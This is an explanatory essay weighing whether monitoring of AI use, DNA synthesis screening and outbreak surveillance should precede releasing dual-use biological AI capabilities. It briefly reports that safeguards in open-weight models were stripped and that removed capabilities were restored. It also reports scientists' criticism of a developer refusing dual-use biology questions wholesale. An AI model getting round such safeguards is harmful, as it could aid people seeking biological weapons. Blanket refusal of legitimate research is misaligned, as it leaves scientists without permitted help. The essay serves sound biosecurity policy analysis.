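# Whether monitoring should come before the release of dual-use AI capabilities in biology

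## What is released, what is monitored, and why the order matters

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems help biologists predict the shapes of proteins, plan experiments and look for new drugs. Some of the same abilities could also help a person who wants to start an epidemic, so specialists call them dual-use. Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who heads work on AI and biology at RAND, an American policy research institute, gives an example in RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026). She says that a model with strong knowledge of biological systems can support diagnostics, research and teaching, but could also give harmful ideas to someone who wants to misuse it. Developers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of their models, but the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, points out that this is hard to do without also damaging the models' knowledge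 of vaccines and disease.

Governments and companies can require that tools for detecting misuse and outbreaks work before developers release a new capability, or they can allow the release and build the tools alongside it. The order matters because a developer who publishes a model's parameters cannot recall them, and a national system for spotting outbreaks takes legislation, public money and time to build. A rule that made every release wait for every tool could delay medical research for years. With no rule at all, people could have a dangerous capability for some time before anyone was able to notice its misuse.

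The danger a capability adds depends on its uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with an AI system than with other available resources, such as the internet. In their review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) explain that uplift varies between users. A lone novice gains information and help with troubleshooting but still lacks the practical skill needed for laboratory work. A state programme is already highly capable, so its relative gain is smaller, but even a modest gain could matter more because the programme has specialists and good equipment. One leading model outscored virologists on written questions about laboratory problems, but that result alone does not show that a beginner can do more in the laboratory with the model.

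### Kinds of AI system

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, work mainly with language. They answer questions, summarise papers, write code and suggest why an experiment failed. Most public discussion of AI and biological weapons concerns these models, because people can use them without technical training.

Biological design tools are AI models trained on biological data to predict or propose proteins, genomes or other biological molecules. AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. RFdiffusion proposes proteins that do not exist in nature, to fit a function the user specifies. Evo 2, trained on about nine trillion DNA base pairs, generates long stretches of genetic sequence. These tools return a structure or a sequence without advice, so users must already know what to ask for and what to do with the answer.

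Agents linked to laboratories form another class. An agent is a model running in software that lets it break a goal into steps, use other programs and act on the results. Chan and colleagues describe two examples. Junior researchers used CRISPR-GPT to plan and carry out successful gene-editing experiments. BioMARS combines language models with a two-armed robot and grows cell cultures about as well as people do by hand. Such systems could affect how much practical skill laboratory work requires, and the need for that skill has so far kept many people from doing it.

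These classes are already beginning to overlap. In August 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that Claude, a general-purpose model, had designed proteins that bind to 14 chosen targets, an early step in making a drug. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) adds that the company withholds protein design from general access in its most capable model. A rule would have to apply to both chatbots and biological design tools to cover Claude's protein design as well as RFdiffusion.

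The classes also differ in how tightly they are controlled. Refusals and automatic checks on requests are common in language models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, such measures exist only in theory for biological tools, partly because it is hard to define which output sequences are dangerous. Many of the tools are also openly available. Chan and colleagues cite an inventory of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries. Its compilers examined 57 of the most advanced and found that 82.5% had at least one open component. Of the tools they classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open. Any decision about what should precede release therefore comes too late for many existing tools and can only affect their successors.

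### Forms of release and which ones a developer can withdraw

"Release" covers several arrangements. A developer may limit the model to its own staff, or open it to vetted users, such as research groups whose identity and purpose it has checked. It may offer a public hosted service, where customers send requests over the internet to a model running on computers that the developer or a cloud partner controls. Or it may choose open-weight release, which means publishing the model's parameters, known as weights, so that anyone can download, run and change it.

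Staged access means moving through these arrangements in order, starting with vetted users and widening access as safeguards prove effective. A developer may also stop partway. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Anthropic restricted public access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, in that case because the model was skilled at finding unknown software vulnerabilities.

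As long as the weights stay on controlled computers, the developer can tighten a filter, close an account or take the model down. It cannot take back what users have already learned or designed, so even a hosted release is only partly reversible. An open-weight release is irreversible because the developer cannot update or disable copies on other people's machines. In an interview published by RAND, Guerra says open-weight models support open research and let organisations work without depending on an outside company. She adds that developers lose the power to enforce safety controls, and her team found that capable actors could remove the safeguards built into the models it tested.

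A developer can often repair a mistake in a hosted release if somebody notices it. After an open-weight release, the developer has no remedy even if somebody notices the mistake, so anyone who wants to limit the damage must act at another step on the path to harm.

### The path to harm and RAND's four lines of defence

Analysts at CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, divide that long path into planning stages and physical stages. A person forms an intention and gathers information, then has to obtain materials, succeed at the laboratory work, and release the result. AI bears most directly on the planning. RAND's Guerra calls getting information out of a model one small step, with technical, operational and motivational barriers throughout the rest of the path.

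In August 2026 RAND (2026) published a strategy based on this picture, *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*. It addresses only AI-enabled attacks at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. Guerra and her co-authors propose nine measures, which fall into four lines of defence.

| Line of defence | Measures | Where on the path it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting access to information | Three, including safeguards for open models and managed access to sensitive AI systems | Planning |
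| Limiting access to materials | One: wider screening of products and customers | The step from plan to laboratory |
| Detecting misuse early | Two: real-time monitoring of AI use, and the sharing of warning signs among companies, agencies and governments | Planning and the search for materials |
| Responding and attributing | Three: early warning, attribution and rapid outbreak response | After a release, and before it through deterrence |

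The strategy uses several lines of defence because different attackers fail at different points. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports that the RAND team sorted attackers into six profiles. Cutting off information and materials may stop a lone person with little training. A state programme can get round most such barriers, but its leaders may hold back if they expect investigators to identify them or doctors to contain the outbreak. Ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. The claim that the layers together would lower the risk rests on analysis of attackers and stages, not on a trial.

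People in the debate about release use "monitoring" for activities in three of RAND's four lines. Checks on AI use belong to early detection, checks on DNA orders belong to the control of materials, and early warning of outbreaks belongs to response. People who demand "monitoring first" without saying which of these they mean may be asking for very different things.

### Three kinds of monitoring

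In use monitoring, the host of an AI model checks requests, outputs and accounts. This comes earliest, while a person is still asking questions. Automatic classifiers examine each request and reply in real time, and slower reviews look for patterns across an account's messages over a longer period. The host can see only what happens on its own service, not what the same person does on a competitor's model, with an open-weight model on a private computer, or without AI. False alarms are another problem, because a vaccine researcher and a malicious user may type the same question. The Frontier Model Forum warns that filters can block many legitimate scientific queries and that closer study of users' behaviour can intrude on their privacy.

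Synthesis screening takes place later, when someone orders genetic material. Suppliers of made-to-order DNA and RNA check who the customer is and what they want, mostly by comparing the order with lists of dangerous sequences. Chan and colleagues regard this as a critical control point because it is where a design on a computer becomes a physical molecule, whichever AI model produced the design and whether or not anyone monitored it. Screening misses orders placed with suppliers who do not screen, as well as material obtained without an order. Lists are also a weak basis for judging something new. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* argues that fixed lists will not suffice once novel organisms become relatively easy to design, a capability it considers well beyond today's most advanced systems.

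Biosurveillance is the detection of disease or pathogens in people, animals or the environment. Health agencies gather reports from clinics and laboratories, and some also test wastewater. A newer method, metagenomic sequencing, reads all the genetic material in a sample, so laboratories can find microbes they did not know to look for. Biosurveillance works the same way whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, and whether or not AI played any part. Its great advantage is that it still works after every control on models and materials has failed. But it can detect a pathogen only once it is present, and it does not cover places where nobody takes samples. It also does not establish who or what caused an outbreak, which is the separate task of attribution.

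Each kind of monitoring thus covers some of what the others miss, if someone combines the findings. RAND stresses that activity that looks harmless to one company may be a clear warning when analysts combine it with what a DNA supplier and a government agency have noticed, and that no company, agency or country can build the infrastructure for this alone.

### What "monitoring first" asks for in each case

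Monitoring-first is the position that specified detection tools must be working before a developer releases a capability. For use monitoring on a hosted service, this need not cause much delay, because the developer owns the computers, can write the classifiers while it trains the model, and can switch them on at launch. People still disagree about how well the classifiers must perform and who judges that. However, a monitoring system is exposed to the full variety of honest and dishonest requests only when people outside the company start using the model. A strict demand for proof before any release would therefore be hard to meet, which is one reason to start with a small vetted group.

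If developers had to have use monitoring in place before release, they could not publish the weights of a dual-use model. Nobody hosts an open-weight model for all its users, so nobody can monitor all of its use.

AI developers don't control synthesis screening. Many suppliers already screen, and bringing in the rest and improving the checks depends more on legislation and international agreement than on new inventions. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard study of American biosecurity, still lists mandatory screening of customers and sequences among the measures the United States should introduce. If release had to wait until every supplier screened, the date would depend on lawmakers and the least willing supplier.

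Waiting for biosurveillance would delay release the longest. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues call for a nationwide American system. They say it would need legal requirements for coverage and speed of detection, common data standards, more wastewater testing and metagenomic sequencing, long-term contracts with laboratories, a dedicated team in the federal health department, and a trust fund with matching grants for states and localities. An AI company can pay for parts of this system but cannot create it. ScholarPeer reports that the hardest of RAND's nine measures take more than four years to build. For comparison, the inventory that Chan and colleagues cite shows almost as many new biological AI tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years.

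The Harvard authors call for legal standards of coverage and speed, which people often leave out when they argue that monitoring should come first. If release depends on monitoring, the rules need to specify what share of the population the system must cover and within how many days it must detect an outbreak. Without those numbers, a regulator could withhold approval indefinitely or declare the system ready at any time. AI may also help build the system. In the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense urges the United States to invest in AI-enabled disease surveillance, so a broad hold on biological AI could slow the monitoring that must be in place before the hold can end.

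RAND's researchers warn against waiting for indisputable proof of the danger, because safeguards take years to build and AI would have outpaced them by then. That is a strong reason to start building safeguards now, but people disagree about whether it is also a reason to withhold capabilities in the meantime. Supporters of monitoring first would withhold a dual-use capability until specified detection tools are working. Supporters of staged release would give it to vetted users first and widen access as the safeguards are shown to work. Supporters of immediate release would make it available and build the monitoring alongside it, because they expect delay to do more harm, by holding back medicine and defence, than it prevents.

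## The case for monitoring before release

The monitoring-first position holds that monitoring should come before release. The idea behind it is older than today's AI models, and its supporters applied it first to technology in general and then to research on viruses.

### Defences before dangers

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies safer. He thought it probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, because many independent states could pursue it and any ban would have gaps. Governments could still affect which technologies came first. In biology, Bostrom wanted them to promote vaccines, drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and to delay biological weapons for as long as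 possible. The order mattered to him because a technology is extremely hard to contain once many people have it, and because nobody can learn by trial and error from a disaster that humanity does not survive.

Bostrom came closest to a monitoring-first rule when he discussed an imagined machine that could build dangerous self-copying devices. He argued that states should keep such a machine from spreading until they had deployed reliable countermeasures, and should meanwhile allow only limited, thoroughly monitored uses.

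Twenty years later, *Differential technology development*, by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, turned the idea into advice for research funders and regulators. It used climate policy as its example because low-emission technologies reduce a danger by replacing riskier ones. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), suggests delaying technologies that raise risk and advancing defences, safety technologies and safer substitutes. For a biological AI model, metagenomic sequencing would count as a defence and a classifier on the model's answers as a safety technology. The approach works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives, and Sandbrink et al. found that both are sometimes possible. An AI company controls its own release date but has almost no say over a competitor's.

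Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, doubts that people can reliably tell in advance which technologies are defensive. A missile shield looks like a defence, but a country that has one may feel freer to strike first. In 2002, Bostrom's list of technologies worth promoting included surveillance and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Nielsen suspects that few people today would put superintelligence on such a list, and he expects surveillance to raise risk by default. His objection applies less to sequencing wastewater for pathogens, which has little offensive use, than to reading people's questions to an AI model, which gives the company a power it could abuse. Nielsen also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, since a lock is worth having even if a determined burglar can get past it. A supporter of waiting can likewise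 argue that a delay is worth having even if some people evade it.

In *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, an essay on how AI could strengthen biological defence, Moulange argues that the case for getting the order right is stronger in biology. He draws on a RAND study that found four advantages for attackers. Pathogens spread by themselves, while vaccines need factories and distribution. Attacks cost less than defences. Defenders have to prepare for more than 1,500 known human pathogens, and they have to succeed every time. Defenders do have more money and better facilities, and can mostly work in the open. Moulange concludes that a tool which helps both sides equally, such as protein design, does not improve a society's defences, because attackers keep their other advantages. He thinks detection and attribution, by contrast, help defenders without helping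 attackers. If he is right, governments have good reason to speed up detection tools and to treat them differently from general biological capabilities.

### Esvelt's programme: delay, detect, defend

In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, the biologist Kevin Esvelt (2022) developed the idea into a programme for preventing deliberate pandemics. He expected that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information needed to start one alone. He therefore argued that governments should restrict that information, and the materials, until the whole world had reliable ways to contain pandemic viruses. To gain time, he proposed a treaty against experiments that identify viruses capable of causing pandemics, liability and insurance for catastrophic outcomes, and screening of all DNA synthesis.

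Esvelt proposed detecting pandemics through metagenomic sequencing of wastewater at airports and other travel hubs. Analysts would look for genetic fragments that become more common at an exponential rate, since any pathogen that causes a pandemic must produce that pattern at some point, even before doctors notice unusual patients. He estimated that the United States could cover all 328 of its ports of entry for less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic global network could cost as little as tens of millions. His case for waiting also depends on how early such a network would detect a pathogen.

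Detecting an outbreak does not by itself stop people from falling ill. American and G7 plans aim for a vaccine within 100 days of sequencing a new virus's genome. Esvelt points out that 100 days after scientists in South Africa sequenced the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus, it had infected a quarter of people in the United States and perhaps half of those in Europe. He therefore wanted governments to stockpile protective equipment for essential workers, for less than $300 per person, and to develop lamps that kill airborne microbes without harming people.

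Esvelt would end the delay only when societies can contain an outbreak, which is a much stricter condition than being able to detect one. He wrote that the light-emitting diodes for the lamps he relies on would have to become at least fifty times more efficient to compete on the market. A government that applied his condition to AI models would hold them back for many years.

Applying his argument to AI also raises a problem. Esvelt was writing about virus research and DNA synthesis, and he claimed that the delays he proposed would cost governments nothing and would slow science negligibly, if at all. That is plausible for a narrow group of experiments whose main product is a list of dangerous viruses, but much harder to defend for a protein-design tool or a general-purpose model that scientists use in ordinary medical research.

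### What SecureBio wants in place before a "Bio Mythos" moment

SecureBio, which Esvelt co-founded, argued in August 2026 that monitoring should come before the release of AI models with dual-use capabilities in biology. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* is named after Claude Mythos, a model skilled at finding software flaws. Anthropic first gave access to selected companies and government agencies, which used the time before wider release to find and repair weaknesses in their systems. SecureBio calls this an ad hoc success because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly.

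The next release went less smoothly. When Anthropic released its model Fable to the public two months later, officials feared that users could bypass its safeguards. The Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew the model worldwide. The department has since lifted its restrictions but reserves the right to reimpose them.

SecureBio expects a similar moment in biology and thinks improvisation would be more dangerous there. An AI system can find and exploit a software flaw entirely on a computer, so experts had a fairly clear idea of which abilities to watch for. Biological harm requires physical work, and a model may help a little with many steps without reaching any obvious threshold. SecureBio therefore wants the United States to build what it calls biosecurity assurance infrastructure in advance, and makes three proposals.

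Monitoring before release would give independent evaluators proper access to leading models. Access now varies between companies, which often decide what outsiders may test, and no rule requires them to act on the results. SecureBio would require independent biological testing of any model the federal government buys or deploys. Developers who submit their models and address the risks testers find would receive some protection from liability.

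The proposal would also standardise the tests so that scores for different models are comparable. One example it gives is BioTIER, which checks whether a model consistently refuses dangerous requests while still answering harmless biology questions. Virginia has begun to study a related scheme in which companies would voluntarily submit their systems to expert bodies and earn a seal of approval.

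Under the remaining proposal, unverified users would not have access to advanced biological capabilities by default, and a national standard would replace the separate decisions companies now make about who may use them.

SecureBio wants officials to know what a model can do, and to be able to control who uses it, before the model reaches the public. A government could carry out all three of these proposals without testing wastewater or otherwise looking for outbreaks. Esvelt, by contrast, wanted societies to be able to notice and contain a new pathogen. Both can call their position "monitoring first", but a set of standard tests is much easier to build than a national outbreak-detection system, so SecureBio's version could mean a much shorter delay.

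SecureBio leaves some decisions open, including who may declare that a model has become dangerous and what should happen then. A commenter on its essay also asked how evaluators would prove that a model with a higher test score makes a non-expert more dangerous in a real laboratory. Until someone can answer that, officials can use good tests to find differences between models, but not to decide which model to hold back.

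### How well the premises hold up

The case for waiting rests on the claims that a biological catastrophe could be very large and would spread by itself, that developers cannot undo some releases, that defences take longer to build than models, and that pressure to build defences falls once a product is on sale.

The evidence on the size of the harm is strong. Esvelt observes that COVID-19 showed that even a relatively mild pandemic virus can kill more people than any nuclear device. It is far less clear how much an AI release adds to the chance of such an event. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study in which 153 people attempted laboratory tasks. Novices with access to language models from mid-2025 were not significantly more successful than those without, although they made modestly more progress on intermediate steps. A 2026 study of biological tasks done entirely at a computer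 found that novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. No published study has shown an AI system designing a new human pathogen that then worked in the laboratory.

RAND's Steph Guerra told Axios that most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes substantial uncertainty about how far AI raises the overall risk. The laboratory result is also becoming outdated, since SecureBio's index of scores on biological tests has risen with successive generations of models. The possible loss is large, but nobody has a good estimate of its probability.

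Irreversibility is a reason to delay release mainly for open-weight models, because a company can quickly withdraw a hosted model from everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable. Safeguards that developers build into open-weight models may not last. The developers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, but Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later restored some of the missing ability. It is too late to apply the argument for waiting to the many biological tools that are already open.

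Irreversibility also matters less when a technology is hard to copy. Nielsen gives the example of ASML, which has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines, and thinks rivals might need well over a decade to catch up. Published model weights, by contrast, are extremely easy to copy.

The claim that defences take longer to build fits the record, but the delay has less to do with science than the argument suggests. Esvelt wrote in 2022 that the necessary technologies were within reach and would cost a tiny fraction of existing defence budgets. Four years later, Sherwood-Randall and her colleagues were still calling for a nationwide detection system in the United States. If money and invention were not the main obstacles, legislation and organisation probably were, and holding back a model does not directly speed up either. Moulange adds that a finished tool becomes a defence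 only once someone has checked that the people who run the defences need it, can fit it into their work and get better results with it. Use monitoring on a hosted service is an exception to the claim, because it can be ready at launch.

The weakest claim is that pressure falls after release. SecureBio's own account suggests the opposite, because it describes policymakers who ignore a risk until a release, a demonstration or a failed safeguard surprises them. Mythos pushed the cyber risks of AI to the top of the American policy agenda. Esvelt's account of how concern about biology faded supports the claim better. In the 1970s many people feared that genetic engineering would be the next atomic bomb. Thirty years later the editor-in-chief of *Science* publicly objected when the White House asked for a security review of a paper containing the genome of a virus that had killed more than 50 million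 people. Alarm after a release may therefore be intense enough to produce a 90-minute ultimatum but too brief to sustain a programme that needs ten years of funding.

Companies seem to act when a release is approaching. In 2025 several large developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. The time before a release is therefore a useful time to demand something of a developer. But delaying a release is a poor way to get anything that only a legislature can provide, because the company cannot end the delay itself. Liability rules, which both Esvelt and SecureBio favour in some form, could keep pressure on companies without delaying any model.

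### When waiting is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Let h be the monthly chance that a release enables a catastrophe, and L the resulting loss. Let q be the share of the expected loss that monitoring would avert, and b the monthly benefit of having the capability available.

Releasing without monitoring brings a monthly benefit of b and an expected loss of hL, so its net value is b − hL. Releasing with monitoring has a net value of b − (1 − q)hL, and withholding the capability has a value of zero with or without monitoring. Waiting for monitoring is the best choice only if b lies between (1 − q)hL and hL, because release then has a negative value without monitoring and a positive value with it. If b is above that range, the developer should release at once. If b is below it, the developer should not release even when the monitoring works.

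Suppose, using invented figures, that h is 0.0001, or one chance in 10,000 each month, L is $10 trillion, and q is 0.6. The expected monthly loss is then $1 billion without monitoring and $0.4 billion with it. If the benefit is $0.7 billion a month, immediate release has a net loss of $0.3 billion a month, while release after the monitoring is ready has a net gain of $0.3 billion a month. Waiting is therefore right, and if the monitoring takes 24 months to build, waiting saves $7.2 billion compared with releasing at once.

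The answer depends heavily on h, the monthly chance of catastrophe, which is the figure people know least about. The table varies only h and keeps the other invented figures the same.

| Monthly chance of catastrophe (h) | Range of b in which waiting is right | Best choice if b is $0.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | $0.04 billion to $0.1 billion | Release now |
| 0.0001 | $0.4 billion to $1 billion | Wait for monitoring |
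| 0.001 | $4 billion to $10 billion | Do not release, even with monitoring |

Averaging does not help much. If all three values of h are equally likely, their mean is 0.00037 and the range runs from about $1.5 billion to $3.7 billion. The best choice is then not to release at all, almost entirely because of the highest estimate. Two people can accept the same reasoning and benefits and still reach opposite conclusions if one thinks the danger is ten times as likely.

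The range also shrinks as monitoring gets worse. If q is 0.1, waiting is right only if b is between $0.9 billion and $1 billion. Anyone who argues for monitoring first therefore has to believe it will avert a good part of the loss.

A larger catastrophe does not in itself favour waiting for monitoring either. If the loss L is $100 trillion and the other figures are unchanged, a benefit of $0.7 billion a month would justify release only once monitoring averted more than 93% of the loss. Esvelt writes that the world cannot tolerate even a tiny chance of the worst biological outcomes. Taken literally, this is an argument for withholding the capability until defences are nearly perfect, a much stronger demand than monitoring.

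The calculation leaves out competitors. Suppose a competitor's similar model would create half of the risk anyway. Holding back then averts only the other half, so hL falls to $0.5 billion, below the $0.7 billion benefit, and immediate release is better. But the competitor's customers would also get part of the benefit. If b falls by half too, to $0.35 billion, waiting is better again. The result depends on how soon a competitor's model arrives and on whether it provides a larger share of the benefit or of the risk.

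It also assumes that a developer can reconsider every month, which is not true after an open-weight release. Waiting keeps the choice open while researchers learn more about h, and that can justify some delay even when b is slightly above hL. Monitoring also averts less of the loss after an open-weight release, because the developer can no longer monitor use. If q drops from 0.6 to 0.2, the range becomes $0.8 billion to $1 billion, and a benefit of $0.7 billion would not justify publishing the weights at any point. The same capability could still be worth offering as a hosted service once monitoring is ready.

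Finally, a release may speed up the defences. Under the original figures, if scientists who have the model can finish the monitoring in 12 months instead of 24, immediate release loses $3.6 billion in the first year and gains $3.6 billion in the second, which leaves it level with waiting. If the model shortens the work by more than half, immediate release is better. Moulange's warning applies here too, because the model saves time only if the people building the detection system adopt it.

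## The case against making release wait

In the calculation above, waiting for monitoring was right only if the benefit and danger of release fell within a certain range. People who oppose waiting think the benefits are larger or the danger smaller than that, and they doubt that the wait would ever end. They also ask who gets to use a capability while everyone else waits, a question not covered by the calculation. Few of the people below hold all of these views, and several want more monitoring but object to making release depend on it.

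### Delay costs lives and knowledge

Samuel King and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had used AI to design complete bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. According to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, a mixture of the new phages rapidly overcame bacteria that had evolved resistance to a natural one. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace*, engineers who work on vaccine manufacturing and public health security support continuing such research because phages might treat infections that are becoming resistant to antibiotics.

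Jason Kaelber, who works on AI-accelerated bioengineering and on how viruses jump between species, wrote in War on the Rocks in October 2026 that he expects AI tools for biology to deliver cures before harms, unlike nuclear fission, which produced a bomb before it produced power plants. In 2022, about one in a thousand proteins that researchers designed to bind to a target worked. By 2025 about half did, so a small team can now make progress that one person could not have made in a year. Drug development needs the help. According to *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, the number of approved drugs per $1 billion of research spending halved roughly every nine years between 1950 and 2012. That is a fall of about 99% over the whole period.

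Delaying release would also slow work on defences against pandemics. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), an essay from the University of Virginia, warns that restrictions based on speculation would hold back vaccines and treatments for the next pandemic, when speed matters most.

The harm from delaying a model's release depends on what scientists can do in the meantime. Suppose, with invented figures, that a drug takes ten years to develop by existing methods and a new model would save two of them. If release is delayed by one year, scientists who wait for the model finish in nine years instead of eight, so patients wait an extra year. If release is delayed by five years, scientists do better to start at once with existing methods and finish in ten years, so patients wait an extra two. The time lost on any one project is therefore the length of the delay or the time the model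 saves, whichever is shorter. But if nobody could find a medicine without the model, the time lost keeps growing for as long as release is delayed.

The best reply is that most of these benefits do not require release to everyone. As the Belfer Center points out, an AI-designed drug still has to pass animal tests and clinical trials, and the people who run those work for institutions that a developer can identify and check. Giving a capability to these researchers while withholding it from anonymous users loses much less of the benefit than withholding it from everyone. Kaelber also grants that rising success rates will shrink the team someone would need to produce a dangerous virus. The harm from delay is a strong reason not to keep scientists waiting for years, but it is only a weak reason not to check who they are.

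### The hard steps are in the laboratory

Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by practice and cannot easily pass it on in writing. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, of George Mason University's biodefence programme, has long stressed how hard weapons work is in practice. At a 2024 event covered in Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules*, she rejected the impression that information from AI makes biological weapons easy to produce. She wanted governments to understand what biological models can do before regulating them.

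Those remarks predate today's models, but some biologists who build such tools still take a similar view. Claus Wilke develops AI for protein design and has designed viruses on a computer. *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon*, a September 2026 blog post, quotes his essay at length. Wilke accepts that someone might one day kill hundreds or a few thousand people with an AI-designed agent. He is quite confident that an attack killing millions is not a concern for at least a few decades, because nobody has done the basic experiments it would require and AI does not remove the need for them. He also doubts that a designed virus could do more damage than COVID-19 did.

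The phage study gives the sceptics some support. Wain-Hobson, in *Academics, it’s so simple. Do no harm*, points out that only 16 of the 285 genomes the team built were viable. The model was trained on 14,266 genomes of one group of bacterial viruses, and he says there are far fewer data on the questions that matter for a human pandemic. Kaelber adds that every working design was at least 92% identical to a known virus, and that turning designs into viruses took a lot of skilled manual work.

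If the difficulty lies in the laboratory, governments have reason to put their controls there. Kaelber considers DNA synthesis the clearest point to intervene, because synthetic DNA is the only item on the list of supplies that indicates a particular type of virus, while hospitals and factories commonly use the others. He thinks slowing the leading chatbots would do little, since the design tools that matter are specialised and cost a fraction as much to make. Wain-Hobson, a virologist, wants governments to restrict the most dangerous experiments, and he welcomes a recent American policy that does so.

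The Belfer Center responds that physical barriers still matter but are weakening. Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who spoke at the same event as Ouagrham-Gormley, raised the prospect of automated laboratories that people could run remotely with less expertise. Kaelber expects such laboratories to become more common in the 2030s, and he notes that tens of thousands of workers already have the manual skills. Information may also matter more than the sceptics allow. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio describes a stark difference between receiving a complete answer and trying, probably without success, to assemble it from searches. The randomised trial of novices supports the sceptics on this point, but it tested models from mid-2025.

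A further problem with controlling materials instead of models is that the controls on materials are incomplete. A bill from Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require American suppliers to screen DNA orders, but it was still before the Senate when Coller, in *We Aren't Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats*, urged Congress to pass it. Kevin Esvelt, whom the economist Noah Smith quotes in *AI biosecurity*, calls the defences now in use at this step "woefully inadequate". Anyone who would rely on synthesis screening to make model controls unnecessary therefore has a reason to want the screening in place before models are released, which is one kind of waiting.

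### Defence against viruses we already know

Kaelber takes a middle position. He thinks AI already lets moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in dangerous ways, so he considers biologists such as Wilke complacent for dismissing the risk. But he also thinks that AI cannot invent a virus from nothing, and that nobody can make one without supplies that governments can control. In his view, the near-term threat therefore resembles natural pandemics and older weapons programmes, and defending against it mostly requires the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses, with a few measures specific to AI.

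If that is right, governments should build outbreak detection and vaccine capacity whether or not any company releases a new model. People who disagree about the danger can still agree on this. Smith describes a discussion with the futurist Ramez Naam, who would not accept that AI could bring doomsday viruses within reach. They agreed much more once Smith turned to defences such as early-warning systems for air and water, cleaner indoor air and control of DNA synthesis machines.

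Others doubt that defences designed for natural outbreaks would be fast enough. Jeff Coller observes that the goal of a vaccine within 100 days assumes a virus that emerges from animals in a particular place. The first evidence of a designed pathogen may be sick patients, so scientists would start later. He wants a permanent version of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that bought factory capacity in 2020 before anyone had a working COVID-19 vaccine. His proposal fits Kaelber's view, since it would strengthen defences also needed against natural pandemics. Esvelt's objection is harder to answer because he expects vaccines to fail against an attacker with a good enough design model, although he says such models do not yet exist.

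### A condition that no developer can meet

The strongest supporters of biosurveillance also give the best reason not to make release depend on it. RAND holds that no company or country can build the detection infrastructure alone. If so, a developer can do everything right and still never be allowed to release the capability.

Recent American budgets and staffing make this a practical worry. *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic on the future of biosecurity* reports that the government's 2026 budget proposal would cut $361 million from BARDA, the federal agency that supports development of vaccines and treatments for biological threats. New biosecurity companies have raised money, including $30 million for Valthos, but the essay questions who will pay for their services if the government does not. A Washington Post story listed by Homeland Security News Wire found that the administration's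 biodefence team had dwindled and that its new safeguards were late. Coller thinks a programme might sit unused for decades, so only a statute could keep it alive through several presidencies.

A hold on release that its supporters describe as temporary could easily outlast several generations of models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a one-in-five chance each year that Congress funds a national detection system, and that construction then takes four years. The average wait would be five years for funding and nine for a working system.

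A long wait for monitoring does not prove that release is right. Someone who thinks the danger of unmonitored release exceeds its benefit each month should prefer even an endless wait. But that person is defending a ban and should say so, because legislators might accept a two-year delay and reject a permanent one.

Supporters of waiting can best answer the objection with a deadline. A law could end the hold on a fixed date unless legislators voted to renew it, though the public would then lose the protection if the system was still unfinished. Supporters might also argue that a hold would give AI companies a reason to lobby for the funding, but the companies do not always seem to need that incentive. According to Kaelber, chief executives of the largest AI companies have signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening of DNA orders without any such hold in force.

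### Gated access concentrates power

Limiting a capability to approved users requires someone to approve them. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which researchers had used Claude for work on viruses or toxins that the company considered potentially dangerous. Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that the company banned accounts, moved suspicious users to older and weaker models, and passed its findings to government authorities. Its newest models refuse dual-use biology questions entirely.

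Several scientists thought the company had overreached. The virologist Kristian Andersen told *Science* that many, if not all, of the experiments were basic research, according to *Μπορεί η AI να βοηθήσει στη δημιουργία βιολογικών όπλων;* on the Greek news site Dnews. One of the five projects was a catalogue of toxins for drug development. In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson quotes a professor who worries that such companies can judge a line of research dangerous and "just shut it down". Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, would want to see a researcher's publications, institution and funding before deciding whether work belonged to a weapons programme. A company may have none of this information if it sees only an account and its messages.

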